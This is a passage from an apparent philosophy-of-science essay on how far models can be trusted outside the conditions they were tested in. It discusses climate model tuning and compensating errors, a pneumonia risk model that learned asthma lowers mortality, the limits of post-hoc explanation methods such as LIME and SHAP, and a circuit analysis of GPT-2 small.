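Other adjustments had side effects elsewhere in the model. Keeping more ice in cold clouds lowered the sensitivity, but ice clouds reflect less sunlight than liquid ones, and the extra sunlight thinned the Arctic sea ice. Lowering a humidity threshold also reduced the sensitivity, but it dried out tropical land, and Mauritsen and Roeckner say they don't know how that effect works. The final version had a sensitivity of about 2.8 K and reproduced the observed warming since the nineteenth century very well.

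This agreement is accommodation in the sense of the previous section. Mauritsen and Roeckner make clear that they knew the temperature record and tuned the model to match it. In a survey they cite of 23 modelling centres, 35% called twentieth-century warming an important target and 30% did not consider it at all.

They could also have matched the total warming while leaving the sensitivity high. To see how, they used a much simpler model with two layers, one for the surface and one for the deep ocean. When carbon dioxide doubles, the Earth gains 4.1 W/m² and warms until it loses that much more to space. In the simple model this happens when

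4.1 = bT − 0.04T²,

where T is the warming in kelvins and b is mainly what the clouds determine. With b = 1.65, which represents the tuned model, T is about 2.7 K. With b = 0.85 it is about 7.4 K. (The squared term is why halving b more than doubles the warming.)

The high-sensitivity version warms about 0.5 K too much over the historical period. Strengthening the aerosol cooling from 0.65 to about 1.5 W/m² removes the excess, so an error in the aerosols offsets an opposite error in the clouds. Aerosol cooling grew until the 1970s and then levelled off while greenhouse gases kept rising, so the adjusted version is too cold from the 1960s to the early 2000s. Checking only the total warming would miss this problem. A different compensating error, in how the geographical pattern of warming affects heat loss, could match both the total warming and its timing.

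In a future with much more carbon dioxide and no more aerosol than today, nothing would keep the two versions together.

### Lenhard and Winsberg's argument

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that nobody can test a hypothesis in isolation, because a prediction also depends on other assumptions, such as how the instruments work. A failed prediction shows only that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false. Jebeile and Ardourel (2019), in *Verification & Validation of Simulations against Holism*, point out that a successful prediction is ambiguous too, since it may result from errors that cancel.

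Lenhard and Winsberg (2010), in *Holism, entrenchment, and the future of climate model pluralism*, argue that this problem is especially bad in complex climate models. They start from how the models' parts interact. At each step, the cloud formula uses temperatures and winds that the simulated clouds have just altered, so the model's behaviour is not a sum of separate contributions.

The parts of a climate model become more dependent on each other because modellers develop and tune each new parameterisation inside a model that already contains the others. As a result, a constant may work well only with those other parameterisations. The Hamburg model's old climate sensitivity, for instance, had depended partly on mistakes in its code.

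Modellers also add kludges, which are clumsy repairs that work without a good theoretical reason. Lenhard describes meteorologists who want to study hurricanes and take an atmosphere model from a trusted centre. They seldom know exactly how it was tuned, so they add corrections to their own module to offset its unwanted behaviour. Other programmers then build on those corrections, so removing one may break something that relies on it.

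Lenhard and Winsberg conclude that agreement between the whole model and the data does not confirm the parts, and that scientists can't determine how much each part contributes to the model's successes or failures. They call this confirmation holism. They also expect different models to keep producing different projections, since each has its own history of adjustments.

In his later paper, Lenhard describes the process as an erosion of modularity. He attributes it to the same adjustable constants that make simulation useful by letting scientists model processes that theory alone can't handle. He adds that kludges are not inevitable in principle and that holism comes in degrees.

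### Checking the code separately from the world

Engineers who build simulations have a standard defence against Duhem's problem. They first verify that the program solves its equations correctly, then validate the model by comparing its results with observations. If verification succeeds, a later mismatch must come from the equations, the constants or the data.

Eric Winsberg argued in 2009 and 2010 that testing a model's code often can't be separated from testing the model against observations. For complicated nonlinear equations, scientists can rarely prove that the computer's answer is close to the exact one. They gain confidence in the code from many considerations together, including the model's agreement with observations.

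In *Reconstructing Reality* (2015), the philosopher Margaret Morrison replied that he underestimated the available methods, one of which is the method of manufactured solutions. Suppose a program solves du/dt = −u. A tester picks a convenient function, say u = t², and adds terms to the equation so that this function solves it, which gives du/dt = −u + 2t + t². She then runs the program on the new equation and compares the output with t². The test requires no measurements of the world, and it also works for equations that nobody can solve by hand.

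Jebeile and Ardourel add formal methods, which use logic to prove that a program has some property for every input within stated limits. Their example is an ocean model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses to study storm surges. The model divides the coast and the sea into a mesh of more than 1.2 million triangles. Two engineers, John Baugh and Alper Altuntas, used a program called Alloy to search small meshes for a fault in which two regions touch at only one point. Alloy took less than a minute on a laptop to prove that no mesh up to the size they had specified has this fault. The proof is only about the mesh and covers little of what the ocean model calculates.

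Jebeile and Ardourel think Morrison is right about some fields and Winsberg about many others. Formal methods are common in aerospace and defence. In a 2017 survey of people who build or use simulations, 21.2% reported using formal methods to check models, while 35.8% reported using systematic trial and error.

Lenhard also objects that a cloud formula makes no definite claim until its adjustable constants have values, so modellers can't verify the model first and choose the values later. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that once modellers have settled on values, they can repeat verification and validation separately. Pronskikh (2019), in *Computer Modeling and Simulation*, recommends that nobody alter a verified model during validation, and that scientists simulate the same system with two or more different models. His first rule would be hard to follow in climate science, because tuning the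 full model is such an alteration.

These replies are convincing about code, but they settle little else, as the Hamburg case shows. Finding the programming errors was a success for verification, but the corrected model was further from the observed climate change than the faulty one. A fully verified program can still combine clouds that are too sensitive with aerosols that cool too much.

### Tracing a fault to one part

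Lenhard and Winsberg's claim about failures is easier to test, since climate scientists regularly try to find out which part of a model caused a failure. O'Loughlin (2023), in *Diagnosing errors in climate model intercomparisons*, describes a team at the US National Center for Atmospheric Research whose model became too warm when they gave it new emissions data. After nearly 300 runs with different configurations, they traced the problem mainly to the parts that simulate clouds, which respond to aerosols.

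O'Loughlin makes three objections to Lenhard and Winsberg. First, Lenhard and Winsberg admit that scientists have tracked down some errors, which conflicts with the claim that this is impossible. Second, they don't make clear what would count as knowing "the extent to which" a part is responsible. Third, their examples of failure come from projects that compare dozens of models from different institutions, where the difficulty may come from the number of models and the limited knowledge of each one.

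CESM2, a model from the same American centre, provided another test. Its sensitivity was above 5 K, and it made the last ice age, about 21,000 years ago, much colder than the evidence from that period indicates. In *LGM paleoclimate constraints inform cloud parameterizations and equilibrium climate sensitivity in CESM2* (2022), Zhu, Otto-Bliesner and colleagues substituted different versions of the cloud schemes and traced the excess cold to new formulas for cloud particles and ice formation. They then removed an inappropriate cap on the number of ice crystals and shortened the time step in the cloud calculation. The revised model simulated both the ice age and the modern climate realistically, and its sensitivity fell to 3.9 K.

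Replacing one scheme while leaving the others alone is an intervention on the model, so these experiments show what the scheme contributes in that model, but not that the replacement describes real clouds correctly. *Fixing High-ECS Models* (2022), a conference paper on CESM2 and similar models, raises the possibility that a corrected cloud scheme works only because something elsewhere in the model compensates for it. It also notes that, oddly, scientists had attributed the high sensitivities to cloud schemes that were more realistic than the old ones. A more realistic scheme can make the whole model worse if the old scheme's error had been cancelling another error.

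So Lenhard and Winsberg seem to be wrong that scientists can't trace a model's failures to its parts, but right that the success of the whole model does little to confirm those parts. To confirm a part, scientists have to compare it with the process it represents.

In 2013, Kentaroh Suzuki, Jean-Christophe Golaz and Graeme Stephens compared rain formation in three versions of the Princeton climate model with satellite observations. The versions differed in how large cloud droplets must grow before rain begins. The better a version matched twentieth-century temperatures, the worse its rain formation matched the satellite data. The researchers concluded that the model probably contained compensating errors.

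### Adequate for what?

The philosopher Wendy Parker argued in 2009 that scientists can test whether a climate model is adequate for a particular purpose, such as estimating global warming by 2100 to within half a degree. She argued that they shouldn't try to confirm the model itself, because climate models are known to contain false assumptions.

All three versions of the Princeton model may be adequate for describing the average climate of 1981–2000, but that is little evidence of which of them can explain the warming of the twentieth century. A model could be adequate for projecting global temperature without representing every cloud correctly, but it would have to represent correctly how the clouds' total effect on radiation changes with warming.

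Parker's approach makes the question more manageable, but modellers still face the hardest part, which is to justify expecting a model that fits past temperatures to within half a degree to be as accurate in 2100. The fit itself doesn't justify this, since the Hamburg team's simple model could come close to past temperatures with a sensitivity of either 2.8 or 7 K. An ice age is more informative because it tests the model's response to a large change. But it gives less support once modellers have used it to repair the model, and its climate was colder than today's, whereas the projection is for a warmer one.

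### A neural network in a warmer climate

Machine learning allows researchers to test a cloud scheme directly outside the conditions that produced it. In *Deep learning to represent subgrid processes in climate models* (2018), Stephan Rasp, Michael Pritchard and Pierre Gentine trained a neural network to replace a climate model's formulas for clouds and radiation. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers that learns from examples. The examples came from a more detailed model of an imaginary ocean-covered planet, in which each column of the atmosphere contains its own small simulation of clouds. One simulated year supplied about 140 million examples.

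The network then ran inside the climate model for five simulated years. It reproduced the detailed model's average climate closely and ran about 20 times faster. But when Rasp and colleagues made the sea surface 4 K warmer, the network failed because the temperatures were outside its training data. After they retrained it on both the original climate and the warmer one, it worked for climates in between.

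Nobody can run this experiment on the Earth. It was possible here because the detailed model's results for the warmer planet could be treated as correct, although the real climate might respond differently.

Paul O'Gorman and John Dwyer found something similar in the same year with another learning method, which they trained to imitate a conventional formula for rising moist air. When they trained it on a normal climate, it failed to capture the change to a warm one. It worked in both climates when they trained it only on the warm one, because the warm climate's middle latitudes had conditions like those in the normal climate's tropics. The tested range of a cloud scheme is therefore a range of local conditions, not of global averages. We may be able to learn how clouds will behave in a warmer Spain from weather in today's tropics, but no region today shows how they will behave in warmer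 tropics.

Tom Beucler and colleagues (2024), in *Climate-invariant machine learning*, changed the network's inputs instead of adding warmer examples to its training data. At sea level, saturated air holds about 22 grams of water vapour per kilogram at 27 °C and 28 grams at 31 °C. Air at 80% relative humidity therefore holds about 18 grams at the lower temperature and 22.5 at the higher. If a network is trained only on air at 27 °C or cooler, 22.5 grams is more than any unsaturated air in its training data could hold. If its input is relative humidity instead, it receives 80% in both cases, which is within its training range.

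Beucler and colleagues also replaced temperature with the buoyancy of a rising parcel of air, and rescaled the heat that evaporation carries up from the surface. They trained networks on a cold climate and tested them on a climate 8 K warmer. Networks with the original inputs made large errors, while those with the new inputs stayed accurate. The method worked with data from three atmosphere models.

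The improvement came from physical knowledge that the researchers supplied. They expected clouds to depend more on how close the air is to saturation than on how much vapour it holds, and the test supported this. But they mostly tested the networks "offline", by giving them inputs from the detailed model and comparing the outputs. In a running climate model, a network's errors alter its own later inputs, so good offline results don't guarantee a stable or accurate simulation.

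Results from 2025 show progress on stability but continuing trouble with new conditions. Helge Heuer and colleagues took a learned scheme for rising moist air, trained on data from one climate model, and used it in another. The network estimates its own error, and the model can rely more on a conventional formula where that estimate is large. Versions of this combined model ran stably for 20 simulated years, and some produced more realistic rainfall than the conventional scheme. Relying more on the formula is a sensible way to handle unfamiliar inputs, but it helps only if the network's error estimate is large for those inputs and the formula handles them better.

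Other groups have replaced the whole atmosphere module. Spencer Clark and colleagues trained such a system on simulations of settled climates with one, two and four times the normal amount of carbon dioxide. It gave accurate results for three times the normal amount, which lay between its training examples. When they quadrupled the carbon dioxide suddenly, the simulated atmosphere moved towards its new state far too fast and violated conservation of energy. The training data covered the full range of concentrations but included no climate that was still adjusting.

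Bosong Zhang and Timothy Merlis tested three learned or partly learned models of the atmosphere, trained mainly on the recent past, by warming the sea surface by the same amount everywhere. The models reproduced much of the change in rainfall that a physical model gives. Some departed from well-understood physics in how much land warmed and in how much energy escaped to space, which determines climate sensitivity.

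### How much of a projection rests on physical law

A conventional climate model also extrapolates when it simulates a world 4 K warmer, but some of its parts do not. Physicists have measured in the laboratory how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation, and how much vapour saturated air holds at temperatures far above any in the forecast. Conservation of energy doesn't depend on the climate. For these parts, the modeller is in the same position as the boiler engineer at 140 °C, who could rely on tests of the device's parts although the whole device had not been tested.

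A rough calculation separates the effects of these parts from those of the clouds. If the only change were that the Earth radiated more as it warmed, it would lose about 3.2 W/m² more for each degree, and the 4.1 W/m² from doubling carbon dioxide would warm it by 4.1/3.2, or about 1.3 K. Warmer air also holds more vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker ground and sea, which absorb more sunlight. With such effects but no change in clouds, Mauritsen and Roeckner put the loss at about 2 W/m² per degree, which gives about 2 K of warming. Clouds account for most of the difference between this 2 K and the 2.8 K of their final model or the 7 K of the version they rejected.

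The first 1.3 K of warming follows almost directly from physical law. The next 0.7 K also requires relative humidity to stay roughly constant as the air warms. No law guarantees this, but observations support it. For example, the atmosphere dried as it cooled after the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo. Beyond 2 K, a projection depends heavily on formulas whose constants modelers adjusted to fit the present climate, and its reliability depends on whether those formulas have passed tests like the satellite test.

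For this reason, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change based its 2021 estimate of climate sensitivity on studies of individual processes, the warming since the nineteenth century and the climates of the distant past, rather than simply on the spread of the models. It judged that the sensitivity is likely to be between 2.5 and 4 K. Each of these sources has its own errors, but a modeller's choice of cloud constants can't make all of them wrong in the same direction.

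## A pneumonia risk model that was right only under existing treatment

A prediction about a hospital patient can change the outcome it predicts, because doctors may use it to choose the treatment. Publishing a climate projection has no such effect on how clouds respond to warming. In the 1990s, American researchers built models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and some of the models predicted that patients with asthma were less likely to die.

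### The records of 14,199 patients

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, where treatment costs less and patients are usually more comfortable. They had the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each record contained 46 facts about the patient, such as age, temperature and whether the patient had asthma. It also showed whether the patient died in hospital, as about 11% did.

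Cooper and colleagues used 9,847 of the records to build models by eight methods, including logistic regression (a standard statistical formula that gives each fact about a patient a fixed weight), a neural network, and a program that learns if-then rules. They tested the models on the other 4,352 records and found little difference in accuracy. For every method, fewer than 20 people died among the 30% of test patients (about 1,300) with the lowest predicted risk of death.

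Every patient in the records, including the test patients, was in hospital, so the tests showed only how well the models predicted deaths among people whom doctors had admitted. They did not show whether those 1,300 people could safely have been treated at home. Cooper and colleagues wrote that anyone using such predictions to choose home treatment would need to validate them carefully, preferably in randomised trials. The models also used each patient's most abnormal findings from the first 48 hours in hospital, and a doctor deciding whether to admit someone would not yet have some of those findings.

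### Asthma as a sign of safety

Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that the rule-learning program produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than pneumonia patients in general. This was true of the patients in the records because doctors usually sent people with both conditions straight to intensive care, and the treatment lowered their risk below that of other patients. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk.

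The rule was dangerous because the researchers hoped to use the predictions to decide who went into hospital. High-risk patients would be admitted, while low-risk patients would receive antibiotics and call if they didn't feel better (Caruana, 2017, talk slides). A patient with asthma might therefore have gone home because earlier patients with asthma had done well in intensive care.

The researchers could delete the rule. Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, and they could correct it by changing the weight for asthma. They could not read the neural network this way, but they were sure it had also learned the pattern, since it was trained on the same kind of records. They knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. They were more worried about patterns nobody had noticed. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive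 treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers decided to go ahead only with models they could understand.

### The clause "treatment as usual"

Let r(x, t) be the probability that a patient with features x dies under treatment t, and let T(x) be the treatment that doctors usually choose for such a patient. A model trained on hospital records can estimate r(x, T(x)). A doctor considering sending the patient home needs to know r(x, home), but these records included nobody treated at home.

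To use invented figures, suppose 5% of pneumonia patients with asthma die when treated in intensive care, but 20% would die if sent home. A model trained on the records correctly predicts 50 deaths among 1,000 such patients under existing treatment. If a hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, all 1,000 go home and 200 die, rather than the predicted 50.

The model's predictions depend on the unstated condition that doctors keep choosing treatments as they do now. Using the model to decide whom to admit violates that condition. Lucas raised a similar objection in economics, that a new policy can invalidate the equation a government used to choose it. The hospital's records might not reveal the mistake, because a database of hospital patients leaves out people who die at home.

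Whether asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia, other things being equal, depends on which things are held equal. A comparative clause holds fixed only the factors that asthma does not influence, and asthma influences treatment because doctors respond to it. So the lower risk may be a real effect of having asthma in these hospitals, just as a higher top speed is a real effect of opening Haavelmo's throttle on a flat road. If the clause also holds treatment fixed, asthma raises the risk, and this is the comparison a doctor needs when deciding whether to admit someone.

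### A model that doctors can read term by term

Caruana and colleagues returned to the same 14,199 patients with a newer method, an additive model. If p is the patient's probability of dying, a model of this kind has the form

log(p/(1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms f(xᵢ, xⱼ).

Each of the terms f₁, f₂ and so on is a curve that shows how one fact about the patient raises or lowers the risk, and a doctor can view it on a graph. The method can fit curves of almost any shape, whereas plain logistic regression allows only straight lines. The extra terms cover pairs of facts that matter in combination, such as age and cancer. The pneumonia model had 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs.

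Making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy on this task. Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen survivor. This was 0.857 for the additive model, 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, which combine many decision trees and are much harder to read.

The additive model also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but now anyone could see the term and change it. Suppose a patient's other terms add up to a risk of 10%. If the asthma term is −0.5, the predicted risk falls to 6.3%. A doctor who redraws the term as +0.5 raises it to 15.5%, and none of the other terms changes. (The 0.5 is invented.)

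The records can't show whether +0.5 is the right correction. The test patients received the same intensive care as the others, so correcting the term would probably make the model slightly less accurate on the test. Doctors have to choose the new value from what they know about asthma. They also have to check the model's other terms for asthma, because one of the 46 facts is how many of ten listed diseases the patient has, and asthma is on that list.

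Other patterns in the model might also depend on what doctors do. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected that such patients receive earlier or more aggressive care. The predicted risk was also lower for patients with no recorded value for blood urea nitrogen, a test of kidney function, probably because doctors seldom order it for people who look healthy. If a hospital stopped ordering the test to save money, the model would also lower the predicted risk for some very ill patients.

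The model's predicted risk hardly changed for heart rates between 40 and 120, but the records contained no heart rates in that range because the database stored both normal and missing values as zero. As a result, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. That stretch of the curve only connects the dangerously slow heart rates to the dangerously fast ones, so it is not evidence about patients in between.

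### Explaining the model or explaining the patients

The graph for asthma correctly describes the model because it is part of the model. Its accuracy about what asthma does to people with pneumonia depends on how doctors treat them, which the graph does not show.

Oh and Jin (2026) argue in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* that this gap is unavoidable. Researchers check a model's reliability by comparing its predictions with what happens in the world, and an explanation's faithfulness by comparing it with the model. Neither comparison tests how the world produces its outcomes, so even a perfectly faithful explanation of a perfectly reliable model cannot show that the model works the way the world does. At most it suggests a how-possibly explanation, which itself needs outside support before scientists should take it seriously.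 They apply the same argument to explanations drawn from a network's internal parts.

The pneumonia model is a particularly clear example because the problem can't be blamed on an unfaithful explanation. Doctors recognised the asthma term as misleading because they already knew that asthma is dangerous and that patients who have it go to intensive care. Oh and Jin list such independent theory among the things that can close the gap, along with evidence from better-understood systems and experiments on the phenomenon itself. They accept that reliability can be enough for someone who only wants a prediction, but the pneumonia model's predictions are reliable only if treatment continues as usual.

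Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, points out that the question about the model is usually far easier to answer. If a model stays fixed, gives the same output for the same input and takes little compute to run, an investigator can change one input and see what happens to the output. She can switch asthma from "yes" to "no" in a patient's record and find that the predicted risk rises. This is an intervention on the program, and no one can make the corresponding change to the patient.

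Changing inputs separately can also create impossible patients. In an example Watson cites from Giles Hooker and Lucas Mentch, shuffling pregnancy status among patients to measure how much a model relies on it produces pregnant men. The model's predictions may still be useful to an auditor checking whether it relies on a fact it should ignore. But someone who wants to learn about pregnancy needs a method that uses only combinations of facts that occur in real people.

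Boge and Mosig (2025) argue in *Put it to the Test* that an explanation of a model can still help scientists study the world, provided they turn it into a claim they can test. A hospital could test the suspicion about chest pain by checking whether patients with a history of chest pain are treated sooner, and whether they still do better than others treated equally soon.

Boge and Mosig use scurvy to illustrate the value of a tested explanation. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and the British navy began giving sailors a daily ration in the 1790s. But the remedy kept failing for more than a century, because people boiled the juice, stored it in copper or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. Nobody understood these failures until scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s. The claim that lemons cure scurvy had been correct only with an exclusive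 clause that its users could not yet state.

### A straight line near one patient

Many models have no terms that a doctor can read. One popular way to explain them is LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced it in 2016. To explain a single prediction, LIME makes many altered copies of the input and runs the opaque model on each. It then fits a simple formula to the results, usually a weighted sum of the inputs, and gives the most influence to the copies closest to the original. The weights in the formula are supposed to show which inputs mattered. This is a post hoc explanation in the machine-learning sense.

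Watson compares methods like this to drawing a tangent to a curve. Suppose the opaque model computes x² and the input is x = 1. The tangent there is the line 2x − 1. At x = 1.1 the line gives 1.2 and the model gives 1.21. The error is

x² − (2x − 1) = (x − 1)²,

so it is at most 0.01 for changes of up to 0.1 in either direction. At x = 3 the line gives 5, but the model gives 9. Nothing in the line itself indicates where it stops being a good guide.

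The choice of neighbourhood can also change the explanation. The curve x³ is almost flat near x = 0. If the copies are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the best-fitting line has a slope of 0.006, and the input seems not to matter. If they are spread between −1 and 1, the slope is 0.6. Each line is the best fit for its range, so a user who sees only the slope can't tell how important the input is.

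Models with several inputs raise a further problem, which *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) illustrates with bees, flies and spiders. Told that a creature has six legs and four wings, someone will think it is a bee. If it turns out to have three wings, it is probably a bee that has lost one, but if it has two, it may be a fly. To be a spider, it must have eight legs and no wings. A single weight for wings can't express this, because the effect of losing wings depends on how many are lost and on the number of legs.

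For a pneumonia patient with asthma, LIME might correctly show that asthma lowered the network's predicted risk, and a doctor could then see that something was wrong. But the explanation would apply only to that patient's prediction. The doctor would not discover a similar mistake about pregnancy until she examined the prediction for a pregnant patient, whereas the additive model displays all its single-feature terms at once.

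### Is a simplified explanation good enough?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should make important decisions with models they can understand, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. A simple explanation is wrong about the opaque model wherever the two disagree, and if they agreed on every input, the hospital could replace the model with the explanation. The pneumonia results support her argument, since the readable model was at least as accurate as the opaque ones in the comparison. Her advice is harder to follow for tasks such as recognising images or translating text, where neural networks usually do much better than any model a person can read.

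Mittelstadt and colleagues think simplified explanations can be useful to the right people, and compare them to scientific models such as Newton's physics. Engineers use Newton's physics every day, knowing that it fails for very small objects and very high speeds. A person who receives a local explanation also needs to know where it is accurate, where it fails and where its accuracy is unknown. Without this information, the explanation can mislead her. Mittelstadt and colleagues found that researchers generally avoided testing their approximations or working out where they apply.

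Other philosophers reply that good explanations are often false in some respects. The ideal gas law is easier to use because it leaves out the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, and its success shows that these factors hardly matter in ordinary conditions. LIME likewise leaves out the inputs that made little difference. On this view, the simple formula can be a good explanation even though it works differently from the network.

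This is a good answer to the complaint that LIME's formula is not literally what the network computes, but LIME's users usually know less about its limits than physicists know about those of the ideal gas law. Physicists know that the law fails when a gas is very dense, and why, and they can estimate the error with the van der Waals equation. A LIME user has a line that fits some points near one input, and usually has no theory of where the network's output starts to curve.

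Zerilli, in *Explaining machine learning decisions*, defends simple explanations for the narrower purpose of judging whether a decision is justified. When a council bans tall buildings, residents ask for its reasons and don't expect scans of the councillors' brains. He thinks a brief explanation of a machine's decision is often enough too, if people can use it to predict what the machine will do. One tool for predicting whether offenders will reoffend used 137 variables, but researchers could predict its results from a person's age and number of previous convictions.

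Zerilli's standard works well for the asthma rule. "This patient is low-risk because she has asthma" is short, predicts how the model will treat similar patients and gives a doctor enough information to reject the advice. But the standard requires an explanation to predict the machine's behaviour, and the line 2x − 1 does this near x = 1 but not at x = 3. Zerilli notes that rules inferred from single decisions may not hold more generally.

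*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) accepts these limits and argues that post hoc methods can still produce scientific knowledge if researchers state the limits and test what they find. Its main example is a study of type 2 diabetes by Lukas Klein and colleagues. They trained models to recognise the disease in images of pancreas tissue, then used several explanation methods to see which parts of the images mattered. The results suggested that fat cells lie closer to the islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin, in people with diabetes. Klein and colleagues then measured these distances and found a statistical association with the disease after allowing for age, sex and body mass.

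Most of the evidence here comes from the measurements. They show that the difference exists in the tissue, whether or not the explanation methods described the models correctly, but they don't establish that the fat cells help cause the disease. Oh concedes that he has not turned his idea of stated limits into measurable criteria, so his defence is incomplete for anyone who has to decide whether a particular new input falls inside those limits.

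### Predictions outside the neighbourhood

A user can measure how well a local explanation works in the neighbourhood where LIME fitted it. She can make 300 new copies of the input the way LIME did, run the model on them and compare its outputs with the line's predictions. If the line is accurate enough every time, she can be 95% confident, by the 3/n rule, that it fails on fewer than 1% of such copies. Watson complains that most of these methods report no error rates. Even a perfect score would not show whether the line holds for inputs farther away, as with the boiler device at 140 °C.

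Theoretical results give little hope of a general guarantee. According to Oh, Blair Bilodeau and colleagues proved in 2024 that widely used methods such as SHAP, a relative of LIME, can do no better than random guessing at inferring how a neural network behaves. SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and a reference value among the inputs. This can mislead even when a model has only one input. If the model's output is x(4 − x) and the reference input is 0, then at x = 3 the output is 3 and the input receives a credit of +3. That seems to suggest that raising x further would raise the output, but at x = 4 the output is 0.

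Oh also cites proofs by Shahaf Bassan and colleagues (2024) and Federico Adolfi and colleagues (2025) that many tasks of finding simple, faithful explanations are NP-hard or worse, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as models grow. These proofs concern the worst cases, so they don't show that an explanation of a particular hospital model is wrong. But the model's users can't assume an explanation is faithful just because a respected method produced it, and have to test it on that model.

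Bilodeau and colleagues found that methods designed for a specific question can do much better than general ones. Often the simplest such method is to run the model. To find the output at x = 3, someone can enter 3 and get 9 instead of relying on a line drawn at x = 1. A hospital can enter thousands of realistic patients with and without asthma and count how often asthma lowers the predicted risk. It could then apply the claim "asthma lowers this model's predictions" to the whole group it tested, rather than to one patient.

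No number of such runs would extend the claim to patients who stay at home, because the model learned its predictions from people in hospital, however unusual the details entered. To estimate r(x, home), researchers need outcomes for patients treated at home, and doctors can't ethically send home people they believe to be in danger just to collect them. A trial could randomly assign patients to hospital or home if doctors are unsure which is better. It would leave out most patients with asthma, so for them the hospital would still have to rely on what doctors know about the disease.

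## A circuit in a language model tested on one kind of sentence

Doctors can't send high-risk patients home to see what happens, but a researcher who studies a language model can give it any sentence and change any of the model's internal numbers while it runs. She still has to choose which sentences to try. In 2022, five researchers explained in detail how one model completes one kind of sentence, and others have since tested how far that explanation extends.

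Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019 and which is tiny by today's standards. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", it tends to continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like this from 15 templates, with random names, places and objects. In 100,000 of them, the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. (This compares only the two names. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy at about 80%, presumably because it requires the right name to be the model's first choice among all words.)

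### Heads that copy information between words

GPT-2 small splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It keeps a list of numbers for each token and updates the lists in 12 successive layers. Each layer contains 12 attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head calculates weights for that token and all earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and the head adds information from each token in proportion to its weight. If a head gives "Mary" a weight of 0.9 when updating the list for the final "to", most of the information it adds there comes from "Mary". After the last layer, the list for the final token determines the probability of each possible next token.

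A circuit is a set of the model's parts that is supposed to produce a particular behaviour. Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. They claimed that it finds the names in the sentence, removes any name that occurs twice and outputs the remaining name.

At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads give most of their weight to the first "John" and record its position. S-Inhibition Heads (S for "subject") carry this record to the final "to", where it reduces the weight Name Mover Heads give to "John". The Name Mover Heads therefore give most of their weight to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

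Four other groups support these three. Previous Token Heads and Induction Heads together detect the repetition in a second way. Negative Name Mover Heads lower the probability of the name they give weight to, and Backup Name Mover Heads matter mostly when the ordinary Name Movers are missing.

### Switching heads off

To test what a head does, Wang and colleagues knocked it out by replacing its activity with its average activity on sentences with three different names, such as "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Carol gave a drink to". The average still carries information about the form of the sentence but none about which name occurs twice. Setting the activity to zero gave erratic results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on its usual level.

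They also ran the model on the original sentence while replacing the activity on a single route from one head to another with the activity from a three-name sentence. If the preference for "Mary" dropped sharply, that route mattered. They started at the output and worked backwards, which led them from the Name Movers to the S-Inhibition Heads and then to the heads that detect repetition.

More specific swaps showed that the heads that detect repetition mainly pass on the position of the first "John", which the Name Movers then avoid. Changing the position signal in these heads' output had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-Inhibition Heads. Changing which name was repeated, but not its position, had less than 8% of that effect.

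When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the Name Movers at once, the preference for "Mary" unexpectedly fell by only 5%, because other heads, the Backup Name Movers, took over. A small change after knocking out a part therefore doesn't show that the part was inactive, just as a car's steady speed under cruise control doesn't show that a roof box adds no drag.

### Three scores for a circuit

Wang and colleagues measured performance by the logit difference, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio between the right name's probability and the wrong name's. The whole model averaged 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 in favor of the right name.

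Faithfulness here means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model when everything outside it is knocked out. The circuit's score was within 0.46 of the model's, or 87% of the full performance. However, Wang and colleagues knocked out only attention heads. They left the block of ordinary neurons in each layer running and did not explain what these blocks do, although the model failed at the task without the blocks after the first layer.

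A faithfulness test can also miss duplicates. If a model has two identical circuits and either is enough, finding only one still gives a perfect score. Completeness therefore requires the circuit and the model to respond alike when researchers remove the same heads from both. They did so when the heads were chosen at random and when whole groups were removed. But when Wang and colleagues searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some for which the two scores differed by as much as 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score.

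Minimality requires every head in the circuit to matter. For each of the 26 heads, Wang and colleagues found a set of other heads such that, once those were removed, removing that head too changed performance by at least 1% of the original score. Every head in the circuit therefore affected performance under some condition, but the circuit still left out something that the model could use.

### Sentences that should have defeated the model

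If the model works by removing repeated names, it should make more errors when both names are repeated. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" to the middle of the passage, so that both names occurred twice. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the original sentences. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the extra length did not cause the errors.

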